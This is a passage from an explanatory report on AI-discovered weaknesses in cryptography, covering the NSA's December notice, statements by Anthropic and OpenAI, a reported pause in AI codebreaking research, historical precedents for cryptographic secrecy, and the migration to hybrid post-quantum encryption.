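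The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took a similar view. EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz Says Anthropic Result Does Not Change Current Security Estimates* (2026) reports that the firm saw longer-term questions for module lattices but no change in current security estimates for ML-KEM, ML-DSA or its own lattice-based software, Jolt. This adds little independent support, since Justin Thaler, one of CIRG's 21 members, works with the firm. DeMillo objected to press coverage, including a Journal story, that described the result as cracking advanced encryption.

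### An attack that needs a quantum computer

Anthropic's attack requires a large quantum computer, so it can't support the Journal's claim that AI could threaten encryption before quantum computers are ready. Anyone with such a machine would also have much easier targets. CIRG points out that Shor's method would break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer quantum resources. Most websites still use one or the other to prove their identity.

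The result bears on the claim indirectly. Few people had studied HAWK, which was only a candidate, but many of the world's best cryptographers have studied structured lattices for more than a decade, and ML-KEM already protects a large share of web traffic. If, as Kobeissi said, someone found the attack entirely by prompting Claude, then AI can produce new ideas about the mathematics behind a deployed system, even one that specialists have examined closely. An equally original idea that worked on an ordinary computer would bear on the claim directly. Anthropic looked for one against mainstream lattice systems and says it found no improvement.

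OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has led to theoretical ways to attack structured lattices with ordinary computers. CIRG describes these attacks as separate from Anthropic's result and slightly subexponential, meaning that the work they require grows a little more slowly than exponentially. Smart (2026) derives one in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, but explicitly does not claim that it is practical. The note names ChatGPT as its author, "with a lot of prompting" from the cryptographer Nigel Smart.

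These attacks would meet the Journal's condition, since they need no quantum hardware. But they are even further from practical use than Anthropic's, because they have the same enormous minimum input size that Szeider calculated for OpenAI's method.

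## The NSA's warning and the findings that were not published

Two days after Anthropic released its lattice papers, the US government announced that AI companies had privately told it about discoveries affecting cryptography already in use. Until then, the main public evidence of AI weakening deployed systems had been the McEliece papers and DeepMind's more efficient attacks on 1,024-bit RSA keys. The government published no paper, so nearly everything the public knows comes from a few short official texts, and their exact wording matters more than usual.

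### The NSA's notice of 2 December

The NSA, which breaks foreign codes for the United States and protects the government's own, told the "owners, operators, and vendors" of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. These systems carry classified and military information. The agency did not address its notice to banks or ordinary web users, but it added that critical infrastructure and almost all modern technology also rely on cryptography.

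The NSA explained that "Frontier SI companies" had told the government about discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". (SI stands for super intelligence, the government's term for advanced AI.) It said the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, presented "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The NSA named no company, algorithm or product. It did not describe anything as broken or say how much easier an attack had become. It also did not indicate how much of the "significant threat" came from the discoveries and how much came from quantum computers.

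The NSA also wrote that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt "once the capabilities become available". This implies that they can't yet read what they are storing. The agency gave much the same "harvest now, decrypt later" warning about quantum computers in 2023, so the statement is not evidence that any foreign government has the new findings or has reacted to them. According to the summary line of *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026), the adversaries are waiting for "AI breakthroughs" to mature, but the NSA did not specify which capabilities it meant.

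The NSA published a longer advisory with the notice. In it, the agency tells operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that are common on websites, in software signing and in cryptocurrencies, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. The NSA does not call any of these methods broken or weakened, and the government approves none of them for these networks anyway. For systems that operators can't upgrade yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

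### Three agencies, one country

On the same day, the NSA signed a joint statement with two other US agencies, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Cybersecurity agencies from allied countries often sign such documents together, but no other country signed this one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put out its own statement. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that in this statement the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, urged organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster and recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

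The American agencies repeated that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography", but they wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly because AI was improving so fast.

They had made this assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", so the companies that found the weaknesses also helped judge how dangerous they were. Those companies know the most about the findings but also have an interest in avoiding panic about their own research.

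Read strictly, the agencies' statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. Suppose an attack cost $10 million per key (an invented figure). A foreign government might pay that to read a general's messages, but nobody would pay it to read a shopper's. Such a threat would be immediate without being widespread. Most people would read the statement to mean that the threat is neither, and the agencies may have meant that.

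### Eight companies, two sentences

About ten hours after the agencies' announcements, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, posted a two-sentence statement by eight companies. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) contains the full text. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle strongly supported the government's guidance to move to NIST's post-quantum standards "as soon as possible", and said they were working to help organizations and governments do so.

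The eight companies did not mention AI or any discovery. Even so, Oreskovic (2026), in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies*, reported that the announcement left many observers wondering whether the AI danger to encryption had already arrived. The companies endorsed the three agencies' joint statement, in which the agencies called for urgency but also said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

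Of the eight companies that signed, only Anthropic and OpenAI have said that they found a weakness. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had received a briefing and that the matter was serious. The other companies could have signed because of the older concern that quantum computers are coming, so their signatures do not confirm a weakness.

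### How all three texts can be true

Reuters could not immediately reconcile the NSA's "significant threat" with the agencies' reassurance, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "immediate", which the NSA used to describe how soon it wanted work to speed up, while in the joint statement the word described the danger.

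People often have to start work immediately on a danger that is years away. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, points out in *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) that the advisory's six steps would take months or years, and that some can't start until others are finished. It distinguishes starting the change immediately from finishing it immediately, which would almost certainly cause outages. A plan lasting several years would have been a strange response to an attack that was already available to everyone.

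The two texts also had different readers. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule of thumb for when to worry about a future attack. If the years the data must stay secret plus the years it will take to replace the encryption add up to more than the years until an attack works, some of the data will be exposed.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the replacement takes 5 years and a practical attack is 20 years away. If someone records an encrypted weapons design just before the replacement, and it has to stay secret for 25 years after that, the attack would expose it 10 years too early. If they also record the details of a payment card that expires 3 years later, the card would expire 12 years before the attack. The same discovery would be a significant threat to an owner of military networks but no threat to the cardholder.

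The companies' request to move "as soon as possible" would be sensible advice with or without serious findings, so it does not show whether the findings are serious.

### From press reports to confirmation

On 2 December it was unclear whether the government meant Anthropic's lattice papers or something else. Otto linked the NSA's push to those papers. Matishak and Martin were more careful. They noted that the NSA had written "companies", in the plural, and that its advisory left the lattice standards unchanged, and neither detail fitted that explanation well.

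The press was the first to explain what prompted the warnings. By 5 December, Zvi could cite reports by the Financial Times and The Information that the cause was unpublished findings by both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these findings were distinct from the lattice papers. The two reports shouldn't count as two confirmations, because The Information's was a short briefing that credited the news to another report. Zvi cites The New York Times for the companies' joint warning but not for the unpublished findings.

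The companies then confirmed the main points. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at the two companies had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, whose 2 December announcement referred to them. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

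The statement added that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics "and have always existed". They are therefore not programming errors like Heartbleed, and AI did not create them. In principle, anyone could have found them at any time since the systems came into use.

OpenAI and Anthropic didn't say whether they had "separately" found the same weakness or different ones, or whether either company had tested the other's finding. If they had independently found the same weakness, that would have been a strong check on each other's work, as happened to some extent with HAWK.

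NIST has been less clear than the companies about its own standards. According to Soghoian, who writes on privacy and security, NIST posted a short statement late on 3 December saying that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian points out that the statement appears to be about the published lattice papers and doesn't seem to cover the private findings. The assurance that those findings don't affect the standards therefore comes from the two companies.

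### Official statements, unnamed sources and inference

By 7 December, people were repeating claims of very different quality as if they were one story. The table sorts the main claims.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI companies told the US government about discoveries affecting some cryptography in use | Official: the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office |
| OpenAI and Anthropic made the discoveries, which are unrelated to the lattice papers | Press reports, then official: both companies |
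| There is no immediate threat to the public | Official: both companies |
| The people who know the details have promised to keep them secret | Soghoian's understanding, with no named source |
| One particular algorithm is broken | An unnamed source, relayed by Bruce Schneier |
| The NSA's advisory reveals which algorithm is affected | Inference |

The official claims are the most reliable, but they are selective. OpenAI and Anthropic consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", and they are not publishing their methods. With HAWK, anyone could run the code and watch it recover a key, but outsiders can't estimate the danger of the unpublished findings for themselves. The reassurance therefore depends on the judgement of the people who have seen them.

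Soghoian calls the claims that name an affected algorithm "tidbits" that may or may not come from non-public information. Schneier edited his post to add one such claim and called his source reliable, but he also noted that cryptographers define "broken" differently from most people. They count purely theoretical attacks as breaks, so a reliable source could be right that something was "broken" even if there was no reason for alarm.

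Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic library, instead looked for clues in which methods the NSA's guidance singled out. That is reasonable given how much the guidance leaves out, but the NSA told operators to remove only methods that the government already did not approve, so it had reason to list them regardless of what the companies had found. Officials and companies were also deciding together how much to reveal, so the list may be a poor guide to what they were withholding.

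The silence also made it easier for people to make things up. On 4 December, Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive, made a hoax claim that there was a proof of P = BQP, which would mean that a classical computer could quickly solve every problem a quantum computer can, including factoring. Zvi reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen had to deny it outright.

Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the companies published their statement on 5 December, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief. The statement does not mention the elliptic curves that protect Bitcoin, so it gave traders no basis for either move.

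### "Some cryptographic systems currently in use"

The NSA's phrase "currently in use" excludes findings that apply only to candidates such as HAWK or to cut-down research versions such as seven-round AES. Its word "some" means at least one, but doesn't indicate how many more there are or how widely they are used. OpenAI and Anthropic narrowed this a little when they wrote about cryptography "that protects the internet". They are unlikely to have meant a forgotten cipher in a single company's product, but their wording doesn't indicate how much of the internet's traffic is involved.

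The weakest part of the NSA's wording is the verb in "impact the security," which could describe any result that makes an attack easier, whether it halves the work or reduces it enough for a laptop to finish the job. The phrase could also describe three results that were already public, none of which lets an attacker read ordinary web traffic. The August attacks on McEliece affected a system that Mullvad's customers were using. DeepMind made it easier to forge signatures with some 1,024-bit RSA keys. Anthropic's lattice attack lowered the company's long-term confidence in ML-KEM, which most browsers support. These examples illustrate how broad the phrase is and are not meant to suggest what the private findings contain.

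So a reader can't tell from the phrase whether anyone can carry out an attack today or the findings are only a reason to expect trouble later. Nor can a reader tell what an attack would cost, or which messages or signatures it would expose. The joint statement says the findings are not an immediate and widespread threat, but that could describe anything from a small theoretical improvement to an attack that only a wealthy government could afford.

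The official texts also don't state whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. This is the most important gap for the Journal's claim that AI could threaten encryption first. The NSA mentioned the discoveries "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", which could describe either a separate kind of threat or a new method for quantum computers. Soghoian makes a similar complaint about NIST, whose statement refers only to "quantum-vulnerable" standards and doesn't make clear whether the problem involves quantum computers.

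### Was the coverage overblown?

The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, added "broken" and "major" to what the NSA had written. The piece also said the agency was telling "everyone" to drop compromised systems, although the notice was for the owners and suppliers of government networks. The body of the article was more careful and noted that no AI company had publicly announced a way to crack current public-key encryption. Elon Musk issued a warning just after midnight on 3 December and 29 hours later said there was "no immediate risk".

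Experts quoted in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, wrote that people were reading too much into the advisories, which he considered a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. R Street called the added urgency welcome but "slightly alarmist". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse was imminent.

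The usual reply is that the NSA would not have acted without evidence. R Street itself says the agency is not known for exaggeration. Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning was "quite rare" and had surprised him. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that there were real findings behind it, so anyone who had used "overblown" to mean that there were none was wrong.

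But the reply doesn't prove that the findings are severe. The NSA already wanted these networks to change their encryption, and its rule requiring quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases was due to start on 1 January. Even a modest discovery would have been a convenient reason to repeat advice the agency was going to give anyway. As R Street notes, the recommended steps are the same however much urgency the disclosure adds, so they are weak evidence of how serious the findings are.

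Steps that the companies and the agency took to their own disadvantage are better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic moved the deadline for changing their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, and they restricted internal access to the findings. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has stopped the labs' AI research on codebreaking, and VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". These steps would be excessive for a discovery that reduced an attacker's work by a factor of four. They suggest that the people who have seen the findings take them seriously, or at least worry about what the next models might add to them.

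## Secrecy, disclosure and the reported pause in AI codebreaking research

On 6 December VandeHei reported on the news site Axios that the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause their research on breaking encryption. The request came out of private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models.

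By this account, the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. This could mean that they already have a method to run or that they would still have to search for one. The second would be much less alarming, because a search can fail no matter how much computing power they use.

### What has stopped, and on whose authority

VandeHei could not tell whether all three companies had agreed, but Reuters reported within a day that they had. Its story, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two anonymous sources, only one of whom gave a date for Anthropic's pause.

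| Company | Reported start of the pause | What the company has said |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October | Gave Reuters no comment |
| Google | November | Gave Reuters no comment |
| OpenAI | "Recently", as of 30 November | Referred Reuters to its joint statement with Anthropic |

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they were increasing safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention a pause, but the safeguards cover the models they use internally as well as the ones they sell, so the statement comes close to describing one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went a little further on a podcast the next day, calling codebreaking a "huge national security issue" and saying the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results.

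The pause may not be total. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes a New York Times story of 3 December, the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. The pause also did not stop the companies from publishing finished work. Anthropic released its lattice papers on 30 November, after showing drafts to the government, and DeepMind's papers on 1,024-bit RSA keys also came out that month. No company or agency has announced an end date.

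All the reports describe a request, and none mentions a law or an order behind it. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, so the companies had reason to agree anyway rather than annoy the agency that examines their models.

The NSA is considering firmer restrictions. According to Geo News, it has sent the companies proposed rules that would require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what paying customers can do with AI models in this area, and let the agency see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for contractors who work on its secrets, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. If it did so here, the rule would be the tightest American control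 on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to restrict the use and export of strong encryption programs.

### The case for secrecy

Attackers can use a published method the same day, but defenders may need years to respond. Experts told Basu and Sabin that many organizations don't know which cryptographic algorithms they use, and some will have to replace physical equipment. If the 2005 attack on SHA-1 had been practical from the start, publishing it would have exposed everyone who was slow to replace the algorithm.

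This argument supports withholding a finished method, but stopping the research needs a further reason. The risk of theft is one, because nobody can steal a method that hasn't been found. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worry that China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress of its own.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, accepts this but thinks it achieves little, because the companies put far more effort into improving their models than into breaking encryption. A spy who copied the model itself could use it to try to break encryption at home. Mowshowitz still supports letting the government decide, as Altman does, and would accept a pause if the consequences of breaking encryption were bad enough. VandeHei calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking".

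It is also hard to keep a discovery secret after warning the public about it. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. Software companies released fixes on 8 July, and he planned to withhold the details for about a month so that people had time to install the fixes. Other researchers worked out the flaw and put it online within two weeks. They already knew there was something to find, and establishing that is a large part of the difficulty in research. The December announcements also told everyone there was something to find, although the companies withheld their methods and the dates of their discoveries. Kaminsky's flaw was also much easier to guess, because the fixes showed which part of the software to look at.

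### The case for publication

People outside the companies can check a published result. Readers found the error in Yilei Chen's claimed attack on lattices within eight days. If he had shown it only to a government, officials might have spent months preparing for an attack that didn't work. The 2026 findings are unpublished, so only the few people allowed to see them can look for errors.

Publication also lets users judge their own risk. After the August paper on McEliece, Germany's BSI and Mullvad's customers could weigh the estimates. Users of whatever systems the private findings affect can't do the same, and Soghoian complains that they have only hints to work from. He adds that if experts who know the details disclosed them, they would risk losing access to what may be the biggest event of their careers.

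Several critics object to the pause without demanding that the companies publish everything. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, wants discoveries that threaten systems in use to go through responsible disclosure, which can mean holding back details while people fix those systems. But in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) opposes slowing discovery itself. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field, though that could equally be a reason to keep quiet about attacks. Castro (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. He argues that stopping researchers from finding flaws could leave consumers, businesses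 and the government more exposed.

OpenAI and Anthropic cited Goldwasser's argument in their joint statement, writing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. By then Anthropic's research had reportedly been on hold for about two months. The companies evidently think the government should have a say in the research, but they don't seem to favor a long pause.

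In the same interview in which he backed the government, Altman raised the practical difficulty of stopping work on attacks while continuing work on defence. Designers make a new algorithm resistant by looking for attacks on it, and those attacks may also work on older algorithms. Safeguards on commercial models can't easily separate the two kinds of work either. Saarinen helped to refute the June attack on HAWK by trying to build it with AI models, which he couldn't have done with models that refused every such request. The companies' wording covers only "widely used cryptography", which HAWK was not, but it would cover a researcher checking a rumour about RSA.

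Reuters' sources also describe frustration among researchers at the companies. One of them said some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. American AI companies employ many foreign experts and would have to get exemptions for them or move them off the research.

### What a pause can buy

Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Mowshowitz replies that governments have restricted some kinds of mathematics for decades, and that in practice a government can largely ban this kind. Both can be right, since a government can stop three domestic companies from doing this research even if it has no power over a laboratory in Hangzhou.

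How much this matters depends on how far behind the other laboratories are, and estimates vary. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, estimates that Chinese models will make the same discoveries six to nine months later, and Mowshowitz thinks it will take closer to twelve. By early December, Anthropic's pause had used up about two thirds of a 90-day lead, or about a sixth of a one-year lead. Carter expects that rivals who found a weakness first would not disclose it responsibly. Mowshowitz thinks China would use one quietly for spying, possibly to steal the American labs' models, and would probably not visibly damage the internet.

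The reply to Soghoian is that even a short delay gives defenders time to replace weak systems. Mowshowitz estimates that a pause gives them between a few months and a year or two. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish changing their own encryption in the first half of 2027. On that schedule, both will be ready if another laboratory finds the same weaknesses in December 2027, but they may not be if one finds them in March. A hospital that has to replace its equipment will be far from ready on either date.

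But the pause does not slow a foreign laboratory working independently. It delays only attackers who would have relied on American work, by stealing it, reading it or renting an American model. That group includes most criminals and most governments, so the benefit is real, but it lasts only until somebody releases a model of similar ability that anyone can download.

The pause also does more harm the longer it lasts. While the research is stopped, defenders don't learn which other systems are weak, so they can't decide what to replace first. The models keep improving at mathematics in general, and Mowshowitz expects that if the companies resumed the work after a long break, they would start breaking systems rather quickly. A pause of a few months while the owners of the most important systems replace them is therefore much easier to defend than one with no end date.

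### Public-key encryption, invented twice

Governments have kept cryptographic discoveries secret before. In January 1970 James Ellis of Britain's GCHQ wrote an internal paper arguing that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. He had no practical method, but in 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found one almost identical to RSA. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

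GCHQ told its American counterparts about the discoveries but kept them from the public. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their version of key agreement in 1976, and RSA followed in 1977. GCHQ made its work public in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. That was 24 years after Cocks's discovery and 20 years after outsiders had worked out the same method.

The GCHQ case is good evidence that others may soon repeat a secret discovery even without a leak, but not of how long that usually takes. Historians know of the case only because GCHQ chose to reveal it, and an agency would have less reason to reveal a discovery that nobody outside had repeated. The British secret was also a way of protecting messages, so secrecy denied the public a useful tool for a few years, whereas revealing a way to break encryption could have put people in danger.

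### DES and its unexplained tables

The Data Encryption Standard, or DES, was the main American symmetric cipher before AES. IBM submitted it in 1974 to the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), which asked the NSA to help evaluate it. The version that became a federal standard in 1977 had a key of only 56 bits, compared with 128 in an earlier IBM cipher. The tables it used to scramble data had also changed. Neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how the designers had chosen them, and critics suspected a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use.

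In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method called differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how a small change in a cipher's input affects its output. The DES tables resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the IBM team, confirmed in 1994 that the team had known about the method 20 years earlier and had designed the tables to withstand it. IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the tables would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers.

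So the secretive changes to the tables had made DES stronger, protecting users against an attack they didn't know about. But the key was short enough to find by trying the possibilities, a method everybody understood. According to a declassified history of the NSA, the agency had pressed for a 48-bit key and settled for 56 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key this way in 56 hours.

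The DES precedent supports secrecy more than the British one does, since the attack stayed out of public view for about 16 years while DES users had protection against it. But designers who didn't know about the attack couldn't guard against it, and Biham and Shamir used it to break other ciphers, including the Japanese cipher FEAL, published in 1987. For more than a decade, outsiders also couldn't tell whether the NSA had helped or harmed them. They have a similar problem with the December guidance, which comes from an agency that, as Soghoian notes, many cryptographers regard as a malicious actor. The designers of DES also fixed the problem before anyone used the cipher, whereas the systems with the newly found weaknesses are already in use.

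Human researchers rediscovered one another's results after two, four and 16 years. AI may have made such gaps much shorter. Two teams using rival models attacked HAWK at about the same time, and Anthropic and OpenAI proved Valiant's conjecture on the same day.

### The voluntary review of the 1980s

The closest precedent for the NSA's proposed first look began with disputes over cryptography research. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned engineers that publishing cryptography papers might break export law. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and lifted it within months after protests. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then asked universities to help find a compromise.

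A study group convened by the American Council on Education began meeting in 1980 and reported in February 1981. It recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA, which could ask for changes that the authors were free to refuse. Davida sat on the group and dissented, arguing that the restraints were unnecessary.

Some researchers took part in the review, and academic cryptography kept growing. When the NSA objected in 1989 to a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle of Xerox, the company held it back, but the activist John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online. Over the decade, the agency and researchers were able to cooperate without closing down the field. Nobody outside the agency can tell whether the review prevented any harm, because that depends on what would have happened if authors had published the passages they removed.

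The review also dealt with papers already written, while the 2026 pause stops the research that would lead to them. The new arrangement is more likely to hold within the United States because three companies are easier to persuade than hundreds of academics. Researchers in the 1980s could refuse review, but the companies will not be able to if the NSA's first look becomes a requirement.

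## Whether moving to post-quantum encryption answers an AI threat

The December announcements all recommended moving sooner to NIST's post-quantum standards, which were developed to resist attacks by quantum computers. AI can also look for weaknesses that an ordinary computer could exploit, both in RSA and in ML-KEM, one of the post-quantum standards.

Moving to post-quantum encryption should protect against the weaknesses behind the NSA's warning. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the new standards use different mathematics, which those weaknesses don't affect. It is less clear that the move protects against what the next model might find. The new standards were designed to resist ordinary computers too, but so was SIKE, which an ordinary computer broke in about an hour.

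Replacing elliptic curves with ML-KEM could leave some users worse off. Researchers have tried to break elliptic curves with ordinary computers since the 1980s, whereas the structured lattice problem behind ML-KEM dates from 2010. If AI found a fast classical attack on structured lattices but not on elliptic curves, users who had switched would lose their protection. The usual response to this risk is to use both together.

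### Hybrid encryption, step by step

The most common hybrid on the web combines X25519, an elliptic-curve key exchange, with ML-KEM-768, the middle version of the lattice standard. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a White House budget office memo to federal agencies, describes how the two fit into TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol.

1. The browser picks a secret number, calculates a point on the curve from it and sends the point, which takes 32 bytes. In the same message it sends a new ML-KEM public key of 1,184 bytes.
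2. The server sends back a curve point of its own. It also creates a random secret, locks it with the browser's ML-KEM key and sends the locked version, which takes 1,088 bytes.
3. Both sides now share two secrets of 32 bytes each, one from the curve and one from ML-KEM.
4. Each side joins the two secrets end to end and feeds them into a one-way scrambling function. The output supplies the AES keys.

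An eavesdropper who works out one secret still lacks the other half of the input to step 4. Guessing it would take up to 2^256 attempts, and even a nearly correct guess produces an output that looks nothing like the right one. ML-KEM adds 2,272 bytes to each new connection, about as much as a page of plain text.

| What happens | X25519 alone | ML-KEM alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds a practical classical attack on elliptic curves | Exposed | Safe | Safe |
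| AI finds a practical classical attack on ML-KEM | Safe | Exposed | Safe |
| Someone builds a large quantum computer | Exposed | Safe | Safe |
| Someone builds one and ML-KEM also fails | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

The last row matters for long-lived secrets. Once a large quantum computer exists, the elliptic curve adds no protection and the traffic depends on ML-KEM alone. Anthropic's lattice papers have made that dependence less comfortable than it was in October. Combining two post-quantum systems based on different mathematics, as Mullvad does, would avoid this problem.

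Both halves could also fail for the same reason. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being broken by an AI-found attack within ten years (an invented figure). If the failures are independent, the chance that both are broken is 1 in 400. Now suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes good enough to threaten either system. If it does, each independently has a 10% chance of being broken; otherwise, neither is broken. Each system still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that both are broken doubles to 1 in 200, which is still a tenth of the risk of relying on one.

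Experts disagree about whether hybrids are worth the trouble. In his memo, Vought lets agencies use them but calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". More code means more bugs, and bugs have caused most real failures of encryption. The NSA has said it is confident enough in ML-KEM not to require hybrids in national security systems, while Germany's BSI recommends them. Complexity is a weak objection for web browsers, which already run this hybrid on an enormous scale, but a stronger one for a manufacturer that would have to build one into its own equipment. According to *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026), Anthropic recommends hybrids even though it still considers ML-KEM one of the strongest public-key algorithms available.

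### Forged signatures

A hybrid key exchange does not prove who is at the other end. An attacker who can forge a bank's certificate can take the bank's place in the exchange and share keys with the customer's browser. The hybrid still works as designed, but the attacker can read whatever the customer sends.

Signatures can be hybrid too. The signer signs the same data with both an old method and a new one, and the recipient accepts the data only if both signatures are valid. But hybrid signatures take longer to provide protection than a hybrid key exchange, which protects a connection as soon as the browser and the server both support it. A second signature on a bank's certificate does nothing while browsers still accept certificates with only the old signature, because a forger will present one of those. Browser makers can't refuse the old certificates until nearly every website has switched.

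The new signatures are also large. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for an elliptic-curve signature. Opening a web connection typically involves about five signatures, so the total would rise from 320 bytes to about 12,000. Ryan reports that some systems have nevertheless started using ML-DSA to sign software and certificates.

President Trump's executive order of 22 June, published in the Federal Register (2026), gives agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and another year to change signatures. Changing key agreement first makes sense if the threat is a quantum computer, because attackers can record traffic now and decrypt it later, but they can't forge signatures until the machine exists, and outsiders would probably see it coming. The case for leaving signatures until last is weaker if the threat comes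 from AI, because a mathematical discovery could come without warning and attackers could use it on rented computers the same day.

### Crypto-agility, and why it is hard

If nobody can be sure which system will fail, it helps to be able to replace any of them quickly, an ability called crypto-agility. Vought's memo describes some of what this involves. An administrator should be able to change the algorithm in a settings file without waiting for a new version of the program. The two ends of a connection should be able to negotiate which algorithm to use. The hardware that stores keys has to handle the new types.

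Most organizations first have to find out what encryption they use. A program's encryption may be in a library inside another library, written by someone the organization doesn't know of. The executive order gives CISA 270 days (until 19 March 2027) to define a "cryptographic bill of materials", a machine-readable list of the cryptography in a product. Many organizations will therefore start their inventories before the government has settled what an inventory should contain.

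Hardware is a bigger obstacle. Many devices have a public key fixed in a chip at the factory, and the chip uses it to check the first program that runs when the device starts. Designers made the key unchangeable because an attacker who could replace it could run any program on the device. If the signature method fails, no update can repair the device, and a car or an industrial controller sold in 2026 may still be in use in 2045. The NSA warns that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could mean costly hardware replacement later, and some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*.

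Even devices that accept updates may lack room for larger keys, so the NSA tells buyers to insist on spare memory and processing power. The update also has to arrive in time. A device that accepts only RSA signatures will install a new signature method only if the update carries a valid RSA signature. Once attackers can forge those signatures, they can send their own updates, and the device can't distinguish these from the manufacturer's.

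The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026) estimates that updating everything will take years. It asks manufacturers to offer post-quantum updates for products customers already own, though manufacturers may prefer to sell new ones.

Agility is also risky, because a system that can switch to a better algorithm can often switch to a worse one. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker on the network could make many browsers and websites use 512-bit RSA keys, short enough to factor in hours. The websites still supported these keys because of American export rules from the 1990s. Vought's memo therefore recommends that administrators be able to limit devices to acceptable algorithms, although each algorithm they remove leaves one fewer to fall back on.

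### What else there is to switch to

The alternatives to structured lattices differ mainly in size. The table lists the middle versions of four key-agreement systems and the smallest versions of two signature systems.

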